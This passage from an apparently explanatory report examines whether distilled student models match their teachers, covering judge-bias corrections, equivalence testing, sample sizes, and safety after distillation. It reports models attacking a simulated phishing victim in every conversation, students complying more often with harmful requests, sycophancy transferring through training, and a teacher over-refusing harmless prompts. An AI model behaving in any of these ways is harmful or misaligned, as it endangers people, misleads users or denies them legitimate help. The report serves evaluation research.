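Here h is the student's win rate as judged by people on a sample of prompts, p_sample is its win rate as scored by the judge model on the same sample, and p_rest is its win rate as scored by the judge model on the remaining prompts. The weight λ controls how much the judge model's scores affect the estimate. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the result is close to the human win rate alone.

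Suppose people judge 200 of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version and prefer the student on 46% of them. The judge picks the student on 53% of the same 200 prompts and on 50% of the other 550, which suggests that the sampled prompts slightly favored the student. With a λ of 0.35, the estimate is 46% + 0.35 × (50% − 53%), or about 45%. The judge's win rates are too high, but that doesn't matter because the formula uses only the difference between them.

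The standard variance formulas give the precision of each method's estimate from those 200 human verdicts when the true win rate is 40%. Each figure is half the width of the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

| | Judge with q₁ = 0.80, q₀ = 0.70 | Judge with q₁ = q₀ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 14.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.2 points | 5.0 points |

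With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate less than half as precise as the average of the human verdicts alone. Prediction-powered inference is only slightly more precise than that average. The weaker judge's verdicts on all 750 prompts add about as much precision as 40 more human verdicts would, and the better judge's add about as much as 170.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human verdicts alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both, even with an unlimited supply of prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where they estimated GPT-4's win rate. A student's answers may be harder to tell apart from its teacher's than the answers compared in either of those sets,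 so a developer shouldn't expect a judge to be accurate enough in a parity test.

Fiedler compared the methods on the same questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as judge and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Labels needed | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | none | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
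| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | one set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | two sets | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, half the questions | one set, split between models | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, all the questions | two sets | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

Labels covered a third of the questions, about 430 in maths and 240 in biology. PPI++ was the only method that did well in maths. In biology it identified the right winner but estimated Gemma's lead at about three times its true size. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so Gemma's lead probably happened to be larger on those questions.

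One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that its error rates can, in principle, be reused for every later model, while prediction-powered inference needs new human verdicts for each one. It also works when the student's win rate in the labelled sample differs from its win rate on the whole benchmark, a difference that would bias prediction-powered inference. But checking that old error rates still apply to a new student takes new human verdicts, which removes much of the saving. For a single parity claim, prediction-powered inference on a random sample of the benchmark's own prompts is the better choice.

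The sample used to estimate a judge's error rates has to come from the same prompts because a judge's accuracy varies so much by subject. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of 16 small models as judges, found that Qwen2.5-7B judged 95.9% of maths answers correctly but only 58.7% of answers to general reasoning questions, so its error rates on one can't be used for the other.

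Comparing the student directly with its teacher also requires fewer human labels, because one verdict covers both models' answers. If each model is compared with a common baseline instead, people have to judge two sets of pairs. Even the direct comparison would take 50 hours in total if three people each judged 200 pairs at five minutes per pair.

### Unrelated judges and panels

A judge's family can shift a win rate by several points, so it is sensible to use judges from families unrelated to the student and teacher. Unrelated judges may still be inaccurate, even when they agree. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Mistral Large put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 12.7 points. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, despite being from the same family. The two judges came from different companies, but both picked the wrong winner.

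A majority vote among judges doesn't correct the mistakes they all share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still right only 80% of the time.

The judges tested by Laddha and colleagues mostly shared their mistakes. They had to decide whether answers to questions with known solutions were right. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best three-judge panel 89.61%. If its members had made mistakes independently, that panel would have reached about 97%. Two of them were versions of Phi-4, which probably made shared mistakes more likely, but none of the ten panels drawn from the top five judges did better. Some of the apparent shared mistakes may instead be errors in the automatic answer key, which can misread unusual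 formatting.

Letting the judges discuss their verdicts made them less accurate. In the best of these debates, three copies of Qwen3-4B criticised one another's reasoning and were right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for a single copy. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge with the right verdict can switch to a wrong one that another judge states confidently. They tested only one debate format, and only on right-or-wrong questions, so debate might still help with open-ended answers.

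Averaging ratings from several judges can bring them more in line with people's ratings. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged one another's answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Individual judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's, but the ratings averaged over all ten judges had a correlation of 0.89. Averaging cancelled much of the judges' bias, which was large but ran in different directions. One judge rated its own answers 56% above the other judges' average, and another rated its own 21% below. Averaging can't cancel a bias that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for long answers. The correlation was also measured across ten models of varied quality, so it is little evidence of how well a panel can compare two models of similar quality.

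Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of the panel also affects results, changing 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across four model families. Their full panel matched the human verdict on 57.1% of the pairs where two annotators agreed, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. Position bias partly explains this poor result, because it turned many of the panel's verdicts into ties.

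### Adjusted ratings, reference answers and rubrics

Zhang and colleagues' method, UDA, tries to remove bias without human labels. A small neural network adjusts how many rating points each comparison is worth and softens verdicts that look biased. It is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ratings. UDA raised individual judges' average correlation with people's ratings from 0.65 to 0.81, but simply averaging the ten judges' ratings gave a correlation of 0.89.

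A correction method can easily make judges agree more with one another without bringing them closer to human verdicts, so any such method still has to be compared with those verdicts. UDA normally takes into account how similar each answer is to the one the judge would have written. When Zhang and colleagues removed that information, the judges agreed with one another more closely, but their correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no adjustment.

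The evidence for giving judges reference answers is stronger, at least for questions with one right answer. In the early MT-Bench experiment, reference answers prevented most of the cases in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer. The judge's error still needs to be measured, since all of Laddha and colleagues' judges were given the correct answer and the best was still wrong about one time in ten. The top judges had trouble mostly with commonsense questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, they were right 76% to 80% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% on maths. Open-ended requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no reference answer.

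For those prompts, a developer can give the judge a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, though there is less evidence for rubrics. Asking judges to decide separately on qualities such as accuracy and clarity has reduced self-preference by about a third, but Awuni and colleagues cite work in which judges still favored models from their own family even with rubrics.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also lower its accuracy. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.79% to 76.59%. When Phi-4-mini reasoned before answering, telling it to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70%. Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts hardly changed under any of the six instructions in the study. A new rubric can change the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a developer who adopts one has to measure both again.

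### When people disagree

All of these corrections treat the human verdicts as the truth, but people often disagree about which answer is better. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators agreed on about two thirds of pairs and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both were graduate-level researchers in the field, and the study had already dropped a third annotator under quality rules set in advance.

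Careless or random disagreement among raters pushes the student's measured win rate towards 50%. Suppose a large group of people would prefer the student on 40% of prompts by majority vote, and a single rater matches the majority 85% of the time. That rater's verdicts would give the student a win rate of 43%, and a correction based on them would keep this error however many prompts the rater judged. Having three or five people judge each pair and taking the majority reduces this bias, at three or five times the cost.

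Some disagreement reflects people wanting different things from an answer, rather than error. If six readers out of ten prefer the teacher's answer on every prompt, the student's win rate is 0% by majority vote and 40% if each reader's vote counts separately. Both figures are correct. The first measures how often most readers would choose the student's answer, and the second measures how often a randomly chosen reader would. Lee and colleagues note that where preferences are subjective, evaluators may have to estimate the spread of human verdicts. A developer should choose between these measures before collecting any votes, because choosing afterwards could make a clear loss look closer to a draw.

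Dropping the pairs on which raters disagree makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Those pairs are likely to be the close ones, which are hard for the judge too, and a student that nearly matches its teacher will produce many of them.

Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. If the raters and the judge both miss a mistake in a fluent answer, the judge's measured error rates will be too low, and the correction won't remove the resulting error from the win rate. This is another reason to use expert raters on specialist prompts.

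## How many test items does a claim of parity need?

Even a judge that made no mistakes would leave some doubt about a student's win rate, because another few hundred prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that doubt. If every verdict is a win or a loss and the prompts are independent, the interval for a win rate p on n prompts is roughly

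$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a win rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.5 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and ±4.4 points on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard's first version. A student that scores 50% against its teacher on Arena-Hard may have a true win rate between about 46% and 54%. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts, and adding prompts does not remove a judge's systematic errors.

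### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Testing for a difference between two models and finding none is not enough to establish parity. Such a test measures how surprising the scores would be if the models were equally good. As Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017), a guide for psychologists, an unsurprising result may only mean that the test was too small to detect a real difference.

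Suppose a student is truly five points worse than its teacher, and the two disagree on 20% of items. A 100-item test would fail to find a significant difference about 80% of the time, while a 3,000-item test would almost always find one. If a non-significant difference counts as parity, a worse student is more likely to "match" its teacher when the developer uses fewer test items. This mistake is common in other fields too. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant result.

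A statistical test can rule out differences between two models above a certain size, but it can't show that they are exactly equal, so a parity claim needs a margin.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the student is worse than its teacher by at least the margin, and the developer needs evidence to reject it. The developer calculates a confidence interval for the teacher's score minus the student's, and the student passes if the whole interval is below the margin. With a 90% interval, a student whose true shortfall equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority in drug trials, uses a 95% interval, which reduces that chance to 2.5%.

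An equivalence test also rules out a student that is better by the margin or more. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each limit. The student passes if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the teacher lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. Most parity claims need only non-inferiority, since few people would object to a better student. Equivalence suits a developer who wants the student's score to be neither much lower nor much higher than the teacher's.

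The invented results below use a three-point margin and assume that the models disagree on 20% of items.

| Items | Student minus teacher | 90% interval | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | −7.4 to +7.4 | not shown | not shown |
| 3,000 | −1.0 | −2.3 to +0.3 | yes | yes |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | −2.2 to −0.8 | yes | yes |
| 3,000 | +4.0 | +2.7 to +5.3 | yes | not shown |

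The exact tie on 100 items does not support any claim. The student tested on 10,000 items is detectably worse than its teacher but still passes both tests, because the shortfall is smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing 12 models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. All 12 passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin, although four showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

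*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied the method with a model as judge. It set a five-point margin in advance and compared systems on the same 635 pass-or-fail rules. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. It would have needed a seven-point margin to pass against Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper claims only near-parity there. The best GPT-4.1 system would have needed 12 points.

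A pass can also be very narrow. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini using ratings on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, within the margin, so the comparison passed. A 95% interval, the stricter convention in medicine, would reach about 0.25 on the same data, so the comparison might have failed.

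### Choosing the margin before seeing the results

The best reason for choosing a margin is evidence about what people notice or care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel slightly better once their rating changes by 9 millimetres. A chatbot developer could ask users to compare models with known score differences, then find the smallest difference that affects the users' work.

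Without such evidence, researchers often base the margin on the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also reported results for margins of five and seven. This makes the choice easy to inspect but doesn't show that a three-point loss is harmless.

For a distilled student, the margin should also be much smaller than the gap before distillation. *Through the looking glass* applies the same reasoning to drugs, basing the margin on how much of the old drug's known benefit the new drug may lose. Before distillation, Gemma-2-2B was 23.6 points behind its nine-billion-parameter teacher on Arena-Hard, so a three-point margin is demanding. On raw AlpacaEval win rate it was only half a point behind, so it would already have counted as a match under the same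 margin.

A margin that looks small can be large relative to the error rate. In *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024) planned to compare language models with experts at identifying reportable tumours in pathology reports. They assumed the experts were 98% accurate and set a two-point margin. A model at the edge of that margin would make twice as many mistakes as the experts.

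Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin use the smallest difference their sample can reliably rule out. With IFEval's 541 prompts and 20% discordance, that is about 4.8 points for non-inferiority and 5.6 for equivalence. This margin reflects the test's limits, but a clinic or a law firm may not accept a five-point loss.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes it too easy for a developer to get the desired answer. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of language-model designs for equivalent prediction error. Five pairs passed with a margin of 0.02, and all ten passed with 0.03.

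### Did the Gemma-2 student match its teacher?

Gu and colleagues reported Arena-Hard scores of 60.00 for their Gemma-2 student and 61.16 for its teacher, but their main results did not include confidence intervals. If each score came from 500 independent wins and losses against the baseline, the 95% interval for the 1.16-point gap would run from 7.2 points in the teacher's favour to 4.9 in the student's. The 90% interval would support non-inferiority only if the allowed margin were at least 6.2 points.

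That calculation treats the two scores as coming from different prompts, but both models answered the same ones. Some prompts are probably easy for both to win and others hard for both, so comparing the results prompt by prompt would cancel much of the variation. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 48% of prompts. If the student and teacher disagreed on only 20%, the smallest margin the data could support would fall from 6.2 points to 4.4. Paired results would show the actual rate of disagreement, but even 20% wouldn't be low enough to establish parity within three points.

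On MT-Bench, the student led by 0.03 points out of 10. If each question's two replies are averaged and the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of two points across questions, the 95% interval from 80 questions would be 0.03 ± 0.44 points. That margin is larger than the 0.29-point gap between the models before distillation, so 80 questions would be too few to reliably distinguish even the original student from its teacher. Narrowing the margin to ±0.03 would take about 17,000 questions. The standard deviation could be calculated from the paired scores instead of assumed.

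MT-Bench's 160 replies carry less information than 160 independent items would, because a model that misunderstands a question will often do badly on the follow-up too. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a standard adjustment, which multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With two replies per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 160 replies carry about as much information as 107 independent ones.

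### The compression audit

Singh's audit of compressed models is the most thorough check of how developers support claims like these. Across its 1,707 comparisons, the median discordance (the share of items whose result changed) was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

Most of these comparisons had too few test items to show either equivalence or a difference. Among community-made quantized versions of models from 2023, 4.9% could pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, and 69.2% did neither. Among newer models that Neural Magic and Red Hat had quantized, 77.7% were inconclusive. The newer models were closer to their originals, but the tests were still too small to show equivalence for most of them.

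The 16 published claims in the audit came from research papers, model pages and vendors' documents. None stated a margin in advance or came with item-by-item results for the tasks it was about. The closest any came to a margin was one vendor's remark that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

Many of the claims may still be true. Of the 11 that reported enough to check, ten had enough test items for a two-point margin, assuming no true difference and typical discordance for similar models. Those ten also had enough items under the stricter equivalence calculation below. The exception, the paper that introduced the quantization method GPTQ, used 1,838 items against an estimated requirement of 2,010, though 1,838 would have been enough if discordance had been slightly lower. The usual fault was that papers set no standard for parity and left out the data readers needed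 to run the test themselves.

The audit's history shows why a margin has to be fixed early. Singh at one point used each paper's reported score difference as its margin, and five claims appeared to fall short. When Singh returned to the two-point margin registered in advance, one claim fell short.

Distilled students probably disagree with their teachers more than Singh's quantized models do with their originals. Discordance can't be smaller than the gap between two models' scores, so Gemma-2-2B and its teacher must have disagreed on at least 28% of GSM8K problems, compared with a median of 7.7% for the quantized models. The Gemma result isn't a fair guide to students at parity, because that student scored far below its teacher. Nobody seems to have published the discordance of a student whose score equals its teacher's.

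### From discordance to a number of items

Singh's formula for the number of items is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times \text{discordance}}{\text{margin}^2}.$$

The 1.645 means that a student whose shortfall equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 means that a student truly equal to its teacher has an 80% chance of passing, which is the test's power. The formula takes discordance and the margin as fractions, so 20% discordance is 0.20 and a two-point margin is 0.02. At that discordance, the test needs 3,092 items for a two-point margin and 495 for a five-point margin.

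The formula fits a non-inferiority test, although Singh presents it as one for equivalence. An equal student can fail a non-inferiority test only by scoring too low by chance, and the formula allows a 20% risk of this. In an equivalence test, the student can also fail by scoring too high, which adds another 20% risk and reduces the true power to about 60%. Lakens divides the permitted 20% risk between the two sides, replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the two-point requirement to about 4,283 items. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* also gives the same one-sided terms as Singh for equivalence designs.

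| Margin, at 20% discordance | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,366 | 17,129 |
| 2 points | 3,092 | 4,283 |
| 3 points | 1,374 | 1,904 |
| 5 points | 495 | 686 |

IFEval's 541 prompts are enough for a five-point non-inferiority claim at this discordance, but not for a five-point equivalence claim. A two-point claim would take nearly six times as many prompts as IFEval has. By Singh's formula, testing quantized models with a two-point margin would still take around 800 prompts, even though their median discordance on IFEval is only about 5%. That estimate rests on just eight comparisons.

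A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items. In Singh's data, comparing quantized models with their originals required 2,164 items on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, a harder science exam, because the models disagreed less often on GPQA.

These figures assume that the student and teacher are truly equal. If the student is one point worse and the margin is two points, the true difference is only one point from the margin, and the non-inferiority requirement rises from 3,092 items to about 12,400. A developer who expects a small loss should therefore plan for a larger test. If the student is one point better, the requirement falls to about 1,400.

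The formula applies only to answers scored as right or wrong, so it needs adjusting for preference benchmarks. For a direct comparison scored as a win, tie or loss, the variance of the verdicts replaces discordance. Near parity, that variance is a quarter of the share of prompts that aren't ties. Without ties, it takes about 620 prompts to show that a student's true win rate is above 45%, and about 1,720 to show that it is above 47%. Arena-Hard's second version has 750 prompts, which is enough only for the 45% threshold.

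Ties can make a test look more conclusive than it is. In the earlier example, the position-biased judge's reversals turned 84% of prompts into ties, which lowers the requirement for the 45% claim to about 100 prompts. Ties pull the win rate towards 50% and narrow the interval, so an unreliable judge can make parity appear proven with too few prompts.

### Randomness in answers, training and judging

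A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. At the usual settings, a student may get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. This variation adds to the student's discordance with the teacher, so the interval already includes some of it. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the variation. Suppose 8 of the 20 points of discordance come from random sampling. Averaging four answers from each model would cut those 8 points to 2 and lower the two-point requirement from 3,092 prompts to about 2,160.

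Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most probable token, but users may run it with other settings. The workflow study used one run at temperature zero for each system, and the paper cautions that its intervals leave out variation from sampling, from rewording the prompt and from reordering the examples in it. Some randomness can remain even at temperature zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes differences between repeated runs to the provider's servers. The study also couldn't use a paired test because individual results weren't linked across conditions. Saving an identifier with every answer would have made that test possible.

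More test items can't reduce variation from training, because one training run affects every answer the student gives. A training seed sets the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two copies of one design, trained with different seeds, differed in prediction error by 0.013, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.021. The difference is about two thirds of the study's stricter equivalence margin. For another design, the difference between seeds was not significant.

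Singh found a related problem with quantization methods, which use a sample of text to decide how to round a model's parameters. Changing only the sample reversed which of two methods scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Testing one released student is enough if a developer claims only that this student matches its teacher, but a claim that the distillation method produces matching students requires testing several training runs, because the released student may have scored well by chance.

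A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Rerunning it on a sample of pairs shows how often this happens, and averaging repeated verdicts reduces the noise. Reruns don't help if the provider updates the judge between testing the teacher and testing the student, since the update could shift every verdict in the same direction. The scoring software has to stay the same too. In one of Singh's checks, rescoring the same outputs with a different rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

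Testing many benchmarks gives a student more chances to pass by luck. Suppose its true shortfall equals the margin on each of ten independent benchmarks, so it has a 5% chance of passing each. It then has a 40% chance of passing at least one, and a developer could announce only that result. Holm's correction, which *NOLLI* used for its 12 models, guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

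A claim that the student matches the teacher on all ten benchmarks doesn't need this correction, because failing any one test is enough to reject the claim. But a student equal to its teacher, with an 80% chance of passing each test, has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that 11% to 80% would take about 6,700 items per benchmark, assuming a two-point non-inferiority margin and 20% discordance.

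## Does parity on these benchmarks extend to safety and truthfulness?

A student can match its teacher on these benchmarks and still answer questions that the teacher would refuse. Preference benchmarks mostly reward helpfulness, and instruction benchmarks reward following stated requirements. *SafeSteer* (2026), a study of safety distillation, describes all 805 AlpacaEval prompts as harmless, so a model that never refuses loses no points for that. Scores on these benchmarks are also weak evidence of whether a model admits ignorance or keeps to a correct answer when a user objects.

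Tunstall and colleagues described AlpacaEval as mostly focused on helpfulness and said they had not considered whether Zephyr produced harmful output or gave illegal advice. They did report scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Zephyr scored 57.44 and Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 44.92. But Mistral's own chat model, built from the same base as Zephyr, scored 56.28, so Zephyr's distillation probably contributed little to that lead. The comparison didn't include either of Zephyr's teachers.

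### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a good test case because researchers can run the teacher, its six students and the chat models those students started from. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, its 70-billion-parameter student and Llama 3.3 70B, the model that student started from. The table gives the share of each model's responses that GPT-4o classified as safe.

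| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 70B (before distillation) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing a simulated victim | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, but its results against its teacher, R1, were mixed. On the phishing test, both models attacked the victim in every conversation, so the student's parity with R1 is no evidence that it is safe. OpenAI's o3-mini refrained from attacking in 95% of conversations, so the test wasn't impossible.

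Distillation also seems to have made the student's attacks more skilful. They averaged 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1. Llama 3.3 graded the attacks, including its own.

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Llama 3.3 fully or partly refused 3.2% of them, the student 5.2% and R1 4.0%. The student refused only five more prompts than Llama 3.3, which may be chance, but there is no sign that a general loss of caution made it less safe.

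*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares all six students with their starting models on a Chinese safety benchmark. One part tests whether models recognise risky content, using multiple-choice questions. The other measures how often a model responds to risky questions by declining and offering constructive guidance (a "responsible" answer), and how often it gives a harmful answer. R1's scores come from the same team's *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

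| Student, before → after distillation | Risks recognised | Responsible answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
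| Llama 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| R1 (teacher) | 71.4% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

On average, responsible answers fell from 55.6% to 50.7%, but harmful answers also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%, so a developer could report either a loss or a gain. The 14B student recognised risks about 10 points better than its teacher but about 10 points worse than it had before distillation. Calling it "safer than its teacher" on that test would be true but misleading, because it would leave out that decline.

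R1's harm rate of zero also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, another safety benchmark.

### Losing refusals on harmless data

A student can become less safe even when its training data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The teachers were larger chat models from the same families, with seven to nine billion parameters. Training for the distilled version gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities, while a control version used only the reference answers. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful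 requests.

| | SORRY-Bench: before | No teacher | With teacher | HarmBench: before | No teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Every student complied with harmful requests more often after training. In three of the six comparisons, the model trained without a teacher deteriorated slightly more than the distilled one, so learning from a teacher can't be the main cause in those cases. Distillation did seem to worsen the results for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

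All three students also got better at following ordinary instructions, so a helpfulness benchmark would have shown only an improvement. The Gemma student and teacher are the same two models that Gu and colleagues found nearly tied on Arena-Hard. They used a different training method, so their student may have kept its refusals, but its Arena-Hard score doesn't show whether it did.

These results come from training with each model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers during training, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, although its instruction-following also improved much less. They also measured how much training changed the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, its similarity to the original direction was 0.53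 after training with the template and 0.99 after training without it. Llama's compliance on HarmBench still reached 29.8% without the template, so removing it is only a partial remedy.

### Students that kept or gained safety

Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT acquired its caution but not its factual accuracy. They gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity detector. The replies became less toxic as the imitation data grew, because the imitators learned to decline as ChatGPT did. The imitators started as base models with no safety training to lose, whereas R1's students had already been through chat training.

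Distillation can also make safety more durable. The teacher in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was SafeLM-1.7B. Its developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. The student, an ordinary model of the same size, went through on-policy distillation on safety prompts and then standard safety training. A control model had only the standard training.

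Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned both the distilled student and the control on school maths, which tends to weaken refusals. The average success rate of harmful requests across four benchmarks rose by 5.00 points for the student and 11.58 for the control. The student had gained some of the teacher's resistance to harmful requests, but it averaged 48.20% on tests of knowledge, common sense and maths, compared with the teacher's 27.42%.

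A student can even behave more safely than its teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters surpassed its teacher on safety within 200 training steps. The method trains the student only on tokens that matter to the decision to refuse, which leaves out much of the teacher's hesitation and style. *SafeSteer* shifted its teacher's internal activity so far towards refusal that the teacher rejected nearly all of AlpacaEval's harmless prompts. The students did not inherit this over-refusal, which would have made them useless.

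### Truthfulness and calibration

Direct comparisons of truthfulness are harder to find. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tested students with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters, distilled from GPT-2 and an early Qwen model. They measured how strongly each student favoured true answers over common falsehoods, then adjusted its parameters to strengthen that preference. The score improved by 1.6% to 6.1%, with little effect on the student's ability to predict text. This shows that a developer can improve a student's truthfulness after distillation, but the paper gives no scores for the teachers, so the size of any original loss is unknown.

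Admitting ignorance depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Copying a teacher doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher with an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. A student that reproduced that teacher's probabilities perfectly would be just as overconfident.

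What a student is trained on also affects what its confidence measures. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained only on the teacher's top choice became calibrated to that choice, while students trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities did not. The first group's confidence predicted how often they would agree with the teacher, which can differ from how often they would be right. Suppose one of these students gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and agrees with the teacher on 90 of them. If the teacher is right on only 60 of those 90, the student can be right on at most 70 of the 100.

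A well-calibrated teacher can still have an overconfident student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic in situations that the teacher can handle and the student can't. An assistant that hands a task to a person whenever its confidence drops below 60% would then hand over too few tasks. The survey also found that hardly anyone had tested whether calibration transfers to small student agents.

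### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained 15 students on pairs of answers, with one model supplying the preferred answers and another from the same family the rejected ones. The students' sycophancy correlated with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R},$$

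where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model behind the preferred answers and s_R that of the model behind the rejected ones. If the rates are 40% and 20%, the value is about 0.69. If both are 60%, it is zero. The formula therefore predicts more sycophancy from the first pair, even though its preferred model is less sycophantic than either model in the second. Students learn from the contrast between the answers, so a developer can't infer a student's sycophancy from one teacher's score.

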